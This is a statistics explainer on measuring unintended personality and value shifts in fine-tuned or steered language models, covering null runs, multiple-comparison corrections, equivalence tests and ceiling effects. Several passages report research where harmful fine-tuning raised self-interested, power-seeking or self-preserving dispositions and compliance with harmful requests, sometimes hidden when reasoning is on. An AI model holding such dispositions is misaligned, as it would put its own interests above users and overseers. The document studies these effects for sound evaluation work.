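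Null runs on one server also missed some of the variation. The unmodified Qwen scored 2.8 points lower on a later server instance than on the first. The gap almost disappeared when Kaplan excluded replies that took no position, many of which were based on a misunderstanding of the question. Ambiguous replies and differences between servers can therefore combine to look like a shift.

An overall score can hide a change in one disposition. In a preliminary run covering seven dispositions, Qwen's overall alignment fell by 2.6 points after harmful training, which was within the noise, but self-interest alone worsened by about 18 points. When Kaplan repeated the test with new questions, the shift was 12 points. Some shrinkage is expected when researchers follow up a result because it was large, so the repeat is the better estimate.

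### Reasoning on and off

With reasoning on, Qwen seemed almost unaffected by training data that was three-quarters harmful, but the same weights gave very different answers with reasoning off. The table shows the shift in aligned self-interest answers, in percentage points, compared with a copy trained only on correct advice.

| Harmful share of the training answers | Qwen, reasoning on | Qwen, reasoning off | Llama, which has no reasoning mode |
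|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 | Not tested |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 | Not tested |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 | −18.6 |
| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 | −26.5 |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 | −30.6 |

The test could reliably detect a shift of about 3 points, so the −1.2 was not simply an imprecise result. That comparison used different server instances, but differences between servers are far too small to explain the gap between −1.2 and −30.4. The result with reasoning on was precise but applied only to that setting.

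Some of the gap could come from the percentage scale. With reasoning on, Qwen starts near 100% aligned, where a given change in the odds of an aligned answer moves the percentage less. With reasoning off, training on 75% harmful advice reduced the odds from 7.2 to 1.35, a factor of 5.3. The same reduction with reasoning on would have lowered the aligned rate from 96.6% to about 84%, a fall of 12 points. The observed fall was a tenth of that, so the scale explains only part of the gap.

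A little reasoning hid most of the shift. In a separate experiment with the 75% copy, the shift was −20.9 points with no reasoning and −4.7 points after at most 256 tokens of reasoning. Replacing the reasoning with meaningless filler, such as repeated dots, also seemed to hide some of the shift, though this result is less certain. Training may have mainly changed how the model answers directly, because the training answers contained no reasoning. Reasoning may also bring back behaviour from the developer's earlier safety training.

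Kaplan also measured changes in the model's activations along a direction associated with seeking power. The 75% copy had moved 71% as far as the fully harmful copy, which supports the view that training had changed the model. But fine-tuning on correct advice alone caused a shift about twice as large as the additional shift from harmful content, and it did not make the answers less aligned. Activation measures therefore also need a neutral fine-tune as a control.

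If the model in the agreeableness example can reason, the evaluator should measure the shift with reasoning on and with it off, and report the two results separately.

Kaplan trained most copies with only one seed. The three repeats with a second seed gave similar results: −1.2 and −2.3 for Qwen at 75% with reasoning on, −12.1 and −12.4 for Qwen at 100% with reasoning on, and −30.6 and −25.3 for Llama at 100%. Kaplan did not repeat the Qwen run that gave −30.4 with reasoning off, but the effect grew steadily with the harmful share, so that result is unlikely to be an accident of one training run.

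### When the edit changes the noise

An edit can change both a model's average score and how much its answers vary, so the evaluator also needs a null run of the edited model.

In Kaplan's tests without reasoning, the copy trained on correct advice gave aligned self-interest answers 87.8% of the time, compared with 44.8% for the copy trained on harmful advice. The variance of a single answer was therefore about 0.11 in the first copy and 0.25 in the second. If sampling noise increased in the same proportion, the correct standard error of the difference between the copies would be about 29% larger than the one calculated by an evaluator who measured noise only in the first copy and assumed the second had the same amount.

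The evidence is mixed on whether fine-tuning generally raises or lowers noise. Fraser and colleagues ran a test of 440 harmful requests five times on the original models and on fine-tuned versions, all at temperature 0.7. Results generally varied more between runs for the fine-tuned models.

*Evaluation Drift in LLM Personality Induction* reports the opposite for personality questionnaires. It fine-tuned models on personal essays labelled with the writers' traits and tested them with three prompt templates. It takes the 15% to 33% fall in variability mentioned earlier as evidence that fine-tuning makes models less sensitive to rephrasing.

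The figures support that conclusion only indirectly. The prompts asked the model to answer as a person with one of 32 combinations of high and low traits, and the published table gives the spread of answers across those 32 personalities for each template. A smaller spread could mean the model had become more consistent, or that it had stopped following the instruction to play different people. The second explanation is plausible because none of the models reproduced more than 3 of the 32 full profiles. The paper calls the figures variances in one place and standard deviations in another. If they are variances, the standard deviation fell by only about 8% to 18%.

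These results concern different kinds of variation, so they do not necessarily conflict. Fraser and colleagues repeated identical prompts at temperature 0.7, whereas the personality study used temperature 0 and changed the personality in the prompt. An edit could make a model answer the same prompt less consistently, yet also make it less responsive to changes in the prompt.

For the agreeableness example, the evaluator can calculate the variance between the first and second answers to the same prompt in each arm. Suppose it is 0.25 for the unedited model and 0.75 for the edited one, which now often switches between 3 and 5. With 400 answers per arm, the sampling error of the shift is:

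√((0.25 + 0.75) ÷ 400) = 0.05

Using the unedited model's variance for both arms would give 0.035. With 200 pairs of answers in each arm, estimates of two equal variances can differ by roughly 30% by chance, so small differences are not worth interpreting. A threefold difference is much larger than that. The evaluator should report it alongside the shift, because users may notice that the edited model has become less predictable even if its average agreeableness has barely changed.

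## Deciding whether an observed shift is real

A shift counts as real if it is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero, provided the standard error covers every relevant source of noise. The threshold is higher when the evaluator tests many traits. This rule can't show that a trait stayed the same, or that a change is large enough to matter. By this rule, many of the unintended shifts in published edits are real, but the evidence for what caused them is often weaker.

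### The verdict on the agreeableness shift

The same rise of 0.15 leads to different verdicts in the two designs from the earlier calculations.

| Design | Answers per arm | Standard error | Shift in standard errors | p-value | 95% interval for the true shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 items, 6 versions | 300 | 0.094 | 1.6 | 0.11 | −0.03 to 0.33 |
| 40 items, 12 versions | 2,400 | 0.047 | 3.2 | 0.001 | 0.06 to 0.24 |

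In the larger design, an edit with no effect would produce a shift this large about once in 700 tries. In the smaller design, it would produce one about once in nine tries, so the evaluator can't claim that agreeableness rose. The evaluator also can't claim that agreeableness stayed the same, because the interval runs up to 0.33.

The 300 answers may still support a narrower claim about only the ten items in the questionnaire. For that claim, the standard error falls to 0.070 and the shift is 2.2 standard errors from zero. That result is borderline, because the evaluator estimates the error from only six prompt versions.

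Collecting more answers after a result of 1.6 standard errors, and stopping once the shift becomes significant, raises the false alarm rate. An evaluator who checks after each of five equal batches and stops at the first significant result will get a false alarm about 14% of the time instead of 5%. It is better to fix the size of the test in advance, or to run a larger test from scratch and ignore the first result.

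### Testing many traits at once

An evaluator looking for side effects usually tests many traits. If an edit affects none of 30 traits and the evaluator tests each independently at the 5% level, an average of 1.5 traits will appear to have changed. The chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or about 79%.

The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of tests, so with 30 traits a p-value must be below 0.0017 to count as significant. This raises the detection threshold from 1.96 to 3.14 standard errors and the minimum detectable shift by about 42%, from 0.13 to 0.19 in the larger design.

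The rise in agreeableness is 3.18 standard errors (p = 0.0015), which barely passes the corrected threshold. If the evaluator allows for having estimated the standard error from only 12 versions and 40 items, the p-value rises to about 0.004 and the result fails. If the evaluator had named agreeableness as the main outcome before the test, no correction would be necessary and the result would be convincing with either p-value.

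Holm's method gives the same protection against false positives as Bonferroni's and detects at least as many shifts. The evaluator sorts the p-values, compares the smallest with 0.05 ÷ 30, the next with 0.05 ÷ 29 and so on, and stops at the first one above its threshold.

The Benjamini–Hochberg method is more lenient. It limits the false-discovery rate, the expected share of false alarms among the shifts reported as real. The evaluator finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest p-value is at most 0.05 × k ÷ 30, then reports the k traits with the smallest p-values. The table applies both methods to invented p-values for five traits, and the other 25 traits all have p-values above 0.05.

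| p-value | Limit under Holm | Limit under Benjamini–Hochberg | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0004 | 0.0017 | 0.0017 | Significant under both |
| 0.0015 | 0.0017 | 0.0033 | Significant under both |
| 0.0045 | 0.0018 | 0.0050 | Significant under Benjamini–Hochberg only |
| 0.0060 | 0.0019 | 0.0067 | Significant under Benjamini–Hochberg only |
| 0.0120 | 0.0019 | 0.0083 | Not significant after either correction |

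Holm's method suits a claim the evaluator intends to publish as a finding. False-discovery control is better for listing traits to investigate further, where a few false positives are acceptable.

The correction has to cover every comparison the evaluator made, including unreported ones. Chandrahas applied Holm's method to the published accuracies of nine models on MMLU, a test with 14,042 questions. After correction for all 36 pairwise comparisons, three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not significant, although each would have been significant at the 5% level if tested alone. Chandrahas had only the overall accuracies, so a paired comparison on the individual questions might still show significant differences between some of those models.

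### Why a trait picked for its large shift needs fresh items

Among 30 unaffected traits, the largest measured shift will typically be about 2.3 standard errors. That is 0.11 in the larger design and 0.21 in the smaller one, so in the smaller design noise alone would usually produce a larger shift than the 0.15 in the example. Even if the chosen trait really changed, its measured shift is probably too large, because noise in the same direction helped it stand out.

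The trait that moves most in a test may stand out because the edit happened to affect the particular items used strongly. More answers to the same items would not correct this. Kaplan therefore wrote new questions for the two dispositions that had moved most in a preliminary run and based the published results only on the new questions.

An evaluator with a limited budget can screen all 30 traits with the smaller design, then test the two or three largest shifts with the larger design, using new items and wordings. Only the second test needs to support the claim, so the correction for multiple comparisons has to cover just those two or three shifts.

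### Showing that a trait has not changed

A non-significant result may mean that nothing changed or that the test was too weak. An equivalence test can tell these apart. Before the test, the evaluator chooses a margin, the smallest shift that would matter, here 0.15. Two one-sided tests, each at the 5% level, then check whether the data rule out a rise and a fall of at least that size. If they rule out both, the evaluator can say that the trait did not change by a meaningful amount.

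The same calculation gives the equivalence bound, the largest shift that the result still leaves possible:

equivalence bound = size of the measured shift + 1.645 × standard error

Suppose the edited model's conscientiousness rises by 0.02. In the larger design, the bound is 0.02 + 1.645 × 0.047, or about 0.10, which excludes a shift of 0.15. The smaller design has a bound of 0.17, so it does not exclude that shift. It could not do so even if the measured shift were zero, because the bound would still be 0.155.

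The table combines the two kinds of test. An equivalence test at the 5% level uses a 90% interval because it consists of two one-sided tests, each at the 5% level.

| Measured shift | Standard error | Standard errors from zero | 90% interval | Verdict with a margin of 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.047 | 3.2 | 0.07 to 0.23 | A real rise, which may or may not be large enough to matter |
| 0.05 | 0.020 | 2.5 | 0.02 to 0.08 | A real rise, but too small to matter |
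| 0.02 | 0.047 | 0.4 | −0.06 to 0.10 | No change large enough to matter |
| 0.02 | 0.094 | 0.2 | −0.13 to 0.17 | Inconclusive |

Evaluators have to set the margin before they see the results, because someone who has already seen a bound of 0.17 can always decide that only shifts above 0.20 matter.

It is very hard to show that an edit changed nothing else. If a trait is unaffected, the larger design has an 87% chance of excluding a shift of 0.15. If all 29 traits other than extraversion are unaffected and the tests are independent, the chance of excluding that shift for every one of them is about 2%. A developer who claims that an edit had no side effects on 29 traits has probably shown only that no shift was significant. Reporting how many traits passed the equivalence test and listing the bounds for the rest would be more accurate.

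### Ceiling effects

A score near the top of its scale has little room to rise. If the unedited model averages 4.90 out of 5 for agreeableness, no edit can raise the score by 0.15, however much warmer the model becomes. Answers also vary less near the end of the scale, so the standard error shrinks and the result may pass an equivalence test. The evaluator would then report a precise finding of no change, even though the questionnaire could not have measured an increase of that size.

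Ceiling effects are common in tests of values and personality, because developers train models to give socially desirable answers. *Psychological Steering in LLMs* (2025) found openness near the ceiling in its unsteered models, leaving little room to steer it upward. In *From Value Conditioning to Behavioral Shift*, Nie, Mai and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned three open models to raise or lower particular values. Training to raise a value had a much weaker effect on later moral judgements than training to lower one. They suggest that high initial ratings were one reason.

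A change of scale can help. Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, had a judge model score replies from 0 to 100 and converted each score s to:

ln((s + 0.5) ÷ (100.5 − s))

On the converted scale, a rise from 90 to 95 is 3.5 times as large as a rise from 50 to 55, which reflects how little room is left above 90. A rise from 95 to 100 is more than 12 times the 50-to-55 rise, so a judge that alternates between 95 and 100 adds a lot of noise. The conversion also can't reveal a change in a model that already scores 100 every time.

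Hunter and colleagues treat a trait as being at the floor or ceiling if more than half of its initial scores are at most 5 or at least 95. They ignore near-zero shifts in such traits when they use one trait's effect on another to predict the reverse effect. An evaluator using a trait questionnaire can record the share of items on which the unedited model almost always gives the highest-scoring answer. If that share is large, the test needs items that are harder to endorse fully, such as "Forgive people who have cheated me".

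### When a real shift is too small to matter

With enough items and versions, an evaluator can detect a shift of 0.02, which nobody talking to the model is likely to notice. Statistical significance therefore can't show whether a shift matters. Even a rise of 0.15 is only about a fifth of the standard deviation of agreeableness scores among people.

One way to choose the margin is to give the unedited model system prompts that make it warmer by different amounts, measure each version's questionnaire score, and ask raters to compare the replies without knowing which version wrote them. If raters start to notice a difference when the score shifts by about 0.3, a shift of 0.15 is unlikely to matter to users.

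An average can also make an important change look small. If the answer to "Insult people" moves 1.5 steps toward "Very Accurate" and the other nine items stay the same, agreeableness falls by only 0.15. Most users would care more about the changed answer than about a slight fall on every item.

### The reliable change index

Clinical psychologists face a similar problem when a patient's score changes after treatment. In 1991, Jacobson and Truax proposed the reliable change index, which compares the change with the typical difference between two measurements of someone who has not changed:

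standard error of measurement = standard deviation × √(1 − reliability)

standard error of the difference = √2 × standard error of measurement

reliable change index = (score after − score before) ÷ standard error of the difference

Reliability is the share of score variation that comes from stable differences between people. A change counts as reliable if its reliable change index is above 1.96 or below −1.96.

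If the standard deviation is 0.5 and the reliability is 0.8, the standard error of measurement is 0.224 and the standard error of the difference is 0.316. A change must therefore exceed 1.96 × 0.316, or 0.62. The shift of 0.15 has an index of only 0.47.

This threshold is much higher than the 0.09 in the larger design because it applies to one person who completes a questionnaire once before treatment and once after. An evaluator can question a model thousands of times. Lowering the threshold to 0.15 with the same standard deviation would require a reliability of 0.988. Evaluators also shouldn't use a reliability figure from a human questionnaire for a model, because that figure depends on how much people differ from one another.

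In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) applied the index to individual test questions to see what changes between versions of a model. Four small models answered each of 2,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice knowledge test, ten times at temperature 0.7.

| | Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 | Qwen 2.5 to Qwen 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Change in accuracy, in percentage points | +1.6 | +2.8 |
| Questions with no reliable change | 78.7% | 72.0% |
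| Questions that reliably improved | 11.0% | 15.3% |
| Questions that reliably deteriorated | 10.3% | 12.7% |

Both averages rose only slightly because improvements and declines nearly cancelled out. Many of the stable questions had no room to show a change, since 52.4% of all questions for Llama and 67.4% for Qwen were at the floor or ceiling in both versions.

The Qwen changes are hard to attribute to luck. Among the questions that changed reliably, the median change in the share of correct answers was 0.90. The evidence for Llama is weaker. Cacioli uses one standard error for all the questions in a pair, so for Llama a difference of two correct answers out of ten, in either direction, counts as a reliable change. If a model answers a question correctly half the time and does not change, two sets of ten answers will differ by at least that much in about 50% of comparisons. The single standard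 error is therefore much too lenient for questions of medium difficulty, although Cacioli considers it conservative because using separate errors for different levels of difficulty yielded an even larger number of reliable changes.

The Llama figures also conflict with one another. The percentages for the full test imply 426 changed questions, but the paper elsewhere reports 321 improvements and 270 deteriorations, a total of 591, which would leave only about 70% unchanged.

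Checking individual items is still useful for trait scores. In the larger agreeableness design, the shift on a single item has a standard error of about 0.13, so a shift of more than 0.25 is significant for that item. With 40 items, about two would pass that threshold by chance. If 13 items rise by more than 0.25 and two fall by as much, the edit probably raised agreeableness fairly broadly. If 12 rise and nine fall, the edit changed many answers in opposite directions, and those changes mostly cancel out in the average.

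### Unintended shifts in published edits

Nie and colleagues fine-tuned Falcon, Llama and Qwen models on survey answers designed to lower one of ten values, such as achievement or security, and leave the others unchanged. They then had the edited models rate new statements from 1 to 6. The last two columns show the smallest and largest changes in the other values across each model's ten edits.

| Model | Average fall in the target value | Average change in the other values | Smallest | Largest |
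|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 2.56 | 0.18 | 0.05 | 0.41 |
| Falcon3 7B | 2.26 | 0.31 | 0.24 | 0.38 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.39 | 0.56 | 0.40 | 0.89 |

The unintended changes in the other values were all far larger than their standard deviations over three evaluation runs, which were at most 0.02. But those standard deviations reflect only sampling variation, because all three runs used the same edited models. The measure is also an average of absolute changes, so random rises and falls add up instead of cancelling, and even an unchanged model would score above zero.

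If all ten edits to a model have similar noise, the smallest change among them is a rough upper limit on that noise. For Qwen this is 0.05, so most of the 0.41 change that followed the conformity edit is probably a real effect of training. For Falcon the smallest change is 0.24, and one of the edits that produced it was meant to lower hedonism but did not change it. Much of Falcon's average change of 0.31 could therefore come from noise or from fine-tuning in general. Nie and colleagues also trained a control on the same survey questions with the ratings unchanged. Applying the same measure to that control would give a better baseline.

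Hunter and colleagues trained three models toward each of 24 traits and measured the effect on the other 23. Fine-tuning on 50 examples of cooperative replies increased compliance with harmful requests by 0.84, and fine-tuning a model to claim sentience increased self-preservation by 1.10. Both figures are averages over the three models, in units of roughly one standard deviation of the converted judge scores between prompts. With at least 100 test questions per trait, the choice of questions and sampling should give a shift in one model a standard error of at most about 0.14, and both shifts are far larger than that.

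It is less certain that the intended trait caused these two shifts. Fine-tuning Qwen toward the other traits increased its compliance with harmful requests by 0.56 on average. If the other two models behave similarly, cooperation may account for only about a third of the 0.84. Fine-tuning on neutral examples increased Qwen's compliance by 0.15, so part of the effect occurs without a target trait. Hunter and colleagues used one seed per edit and the same training examples for all three models, so a peculiarity of the examples could produce the same side effect in each. The two shifts were also among the largest of several hundred, so a repeat with new examples and seeds would probably find smaller ones.

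*Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (Ong, Sim and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence of the three that the shifts themselves are real. The researchers edited activations in three open models to strengthen or weaken particular behaviours, such as taking initiative. They tested each edit on 96 prompts, with 20 replies per prompt spread over five steering strengths. A judge model scored the replies from 1 to 4 on 67 behaviours. The researchers controlled the false-discovery rate at 5% over all pairs of behaviours in each model.

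Between 33% and 50% of the pairs showed a significant side effect. The median significant effect was 0.20 to 0.25, about twice the smallest effect the design could detect. Steering in random directions changed the scores by only about 0.007, so the side effects did not come from disturbing the model in general. When the researchers recalculated all the effects separately for two halves of the prompts, the two sets of results correlated at 0.73 to 0.86.

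These effects are changes across the full range of steering strengths, so moderate steering would have less effect. The significance tests treat all 96 prompts as independent, but the prompts come from six kinds of task, with 16 prompts each. If a side effect depends on the task, the true uncertainty is larger. The number of side effects is also a poor guide to how many separate things went wrong, because a single pattern, in which replies became more elaborate or more terse, explained about 64% of the variation in the effects.

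A published side effect can also come from training data that show traits other than the intended one. In *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour*, Arora, Schluter and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight models on examples of 15 values and found that the models also expressed other values more often. People who checked the examples recognised empathy in only 38% of those meant to show it, compared with an average of 77% across all values. If fine-tuning on the empathy examples changes another value, the examples may have taught that value directly.

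### What to report

A reader needs to know which sources of error an interval includes. *Population Fidelity* (2026) fine-tuned models toward two national cultures and measured how closely their answers matched each population. It states that some of its intervals cover only repeated sampling, with the survey, prompts and model parameters held fixed. In three runs for one of the cultures, the direction of the overall change stayed the same in only 18 of 24 comparisons. The other six effects were too unstable to interpret, even before considering other prompts or seeds.

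The checklist below uses the larger agreeableness design, with invented figures where the example has not supplied any.

| What to report | Agreeableness example |
|---|---|
| The claim, main trait and margin, all chosen before scoring | The default assistant's agreeableness on IPIP items; shifts below 0.15 do not matter |
| The settings of both arms | Exact model versions, no system prompt, temperature 1, reasoning off, same server |
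| The design | 40 items, half negatively keyed; 12 prompt versions; five answers per prompt; one edited model |
| Missing data | 0.4% of replies unusable before the edit and 0.5% after |
| The shift and its interval | +0.15, with a 95% interval from 0.06 to 0.24 |
| What the interval covers | Items, prompt versions and sampling, but not training seeds |
| Controls | +0.01 in a null run; +0.03 after fine-tuning on neutral examples |
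| All the traits tested, and the correction | Agreeableness as the main outcome; 29 other traits with a false-discovery rate of 5% |
| A bound for each trait reported as unchanged | Conscientiousness +0.02, which excludes shifts beyond 0.10 |
| Use of the answer scale | 22% of answers at 1 or 5 before the edit and 24% after; no change in agreement bias |
| Changes in individual items | 13 items rose by more than 0.25 and two fell by more than 0.25 |

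The evaluator should also publish the answers to each item under each version. Other researchers can then recalculate the standard error if they disagree about which sources of variation matter.

### Signs of an underpowered claim

Small tests tend to exaggerate the effects they detect. In the 300-answer design, only observed shifts above 0.18 are significant. If the true shift is 0.10, the test will detect it less than a fifth of the time, and the significant estimates will average about 0.24. A surprisingly large side effect from a short questionnaire is therefore suspect. In Hunter and colleagues' study, the average side effect was typically about a quarter of the change in the target trait. If an edit raises extraversion by 0.4 and agreeableness appears to rise by 0.5, the agreeableness measurement needs to be repeated with new items.

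Several other features suggest that a test was too small for the claim:

- The error bars come only from repeated runs of one prompt, or the sample size counts every answer as independent.
- The paper claims that an edit had no side effects because no p-value was below 0.05, and gives no equivalence bounds.
- One trait out of many appears in the abstract, with a p-value between 0.01 and 0.05 and no correction.
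- The shift changes sign when the evaluator reverses the answer scale, rewords the items or repeats the run.
- A claim about a training method depends on two or three training runs but uses the usual threshold of 1.96 standard errors. With three runs, the threshold for their average is 4.3, because three results give a very poor estimate of how much the runs vary.
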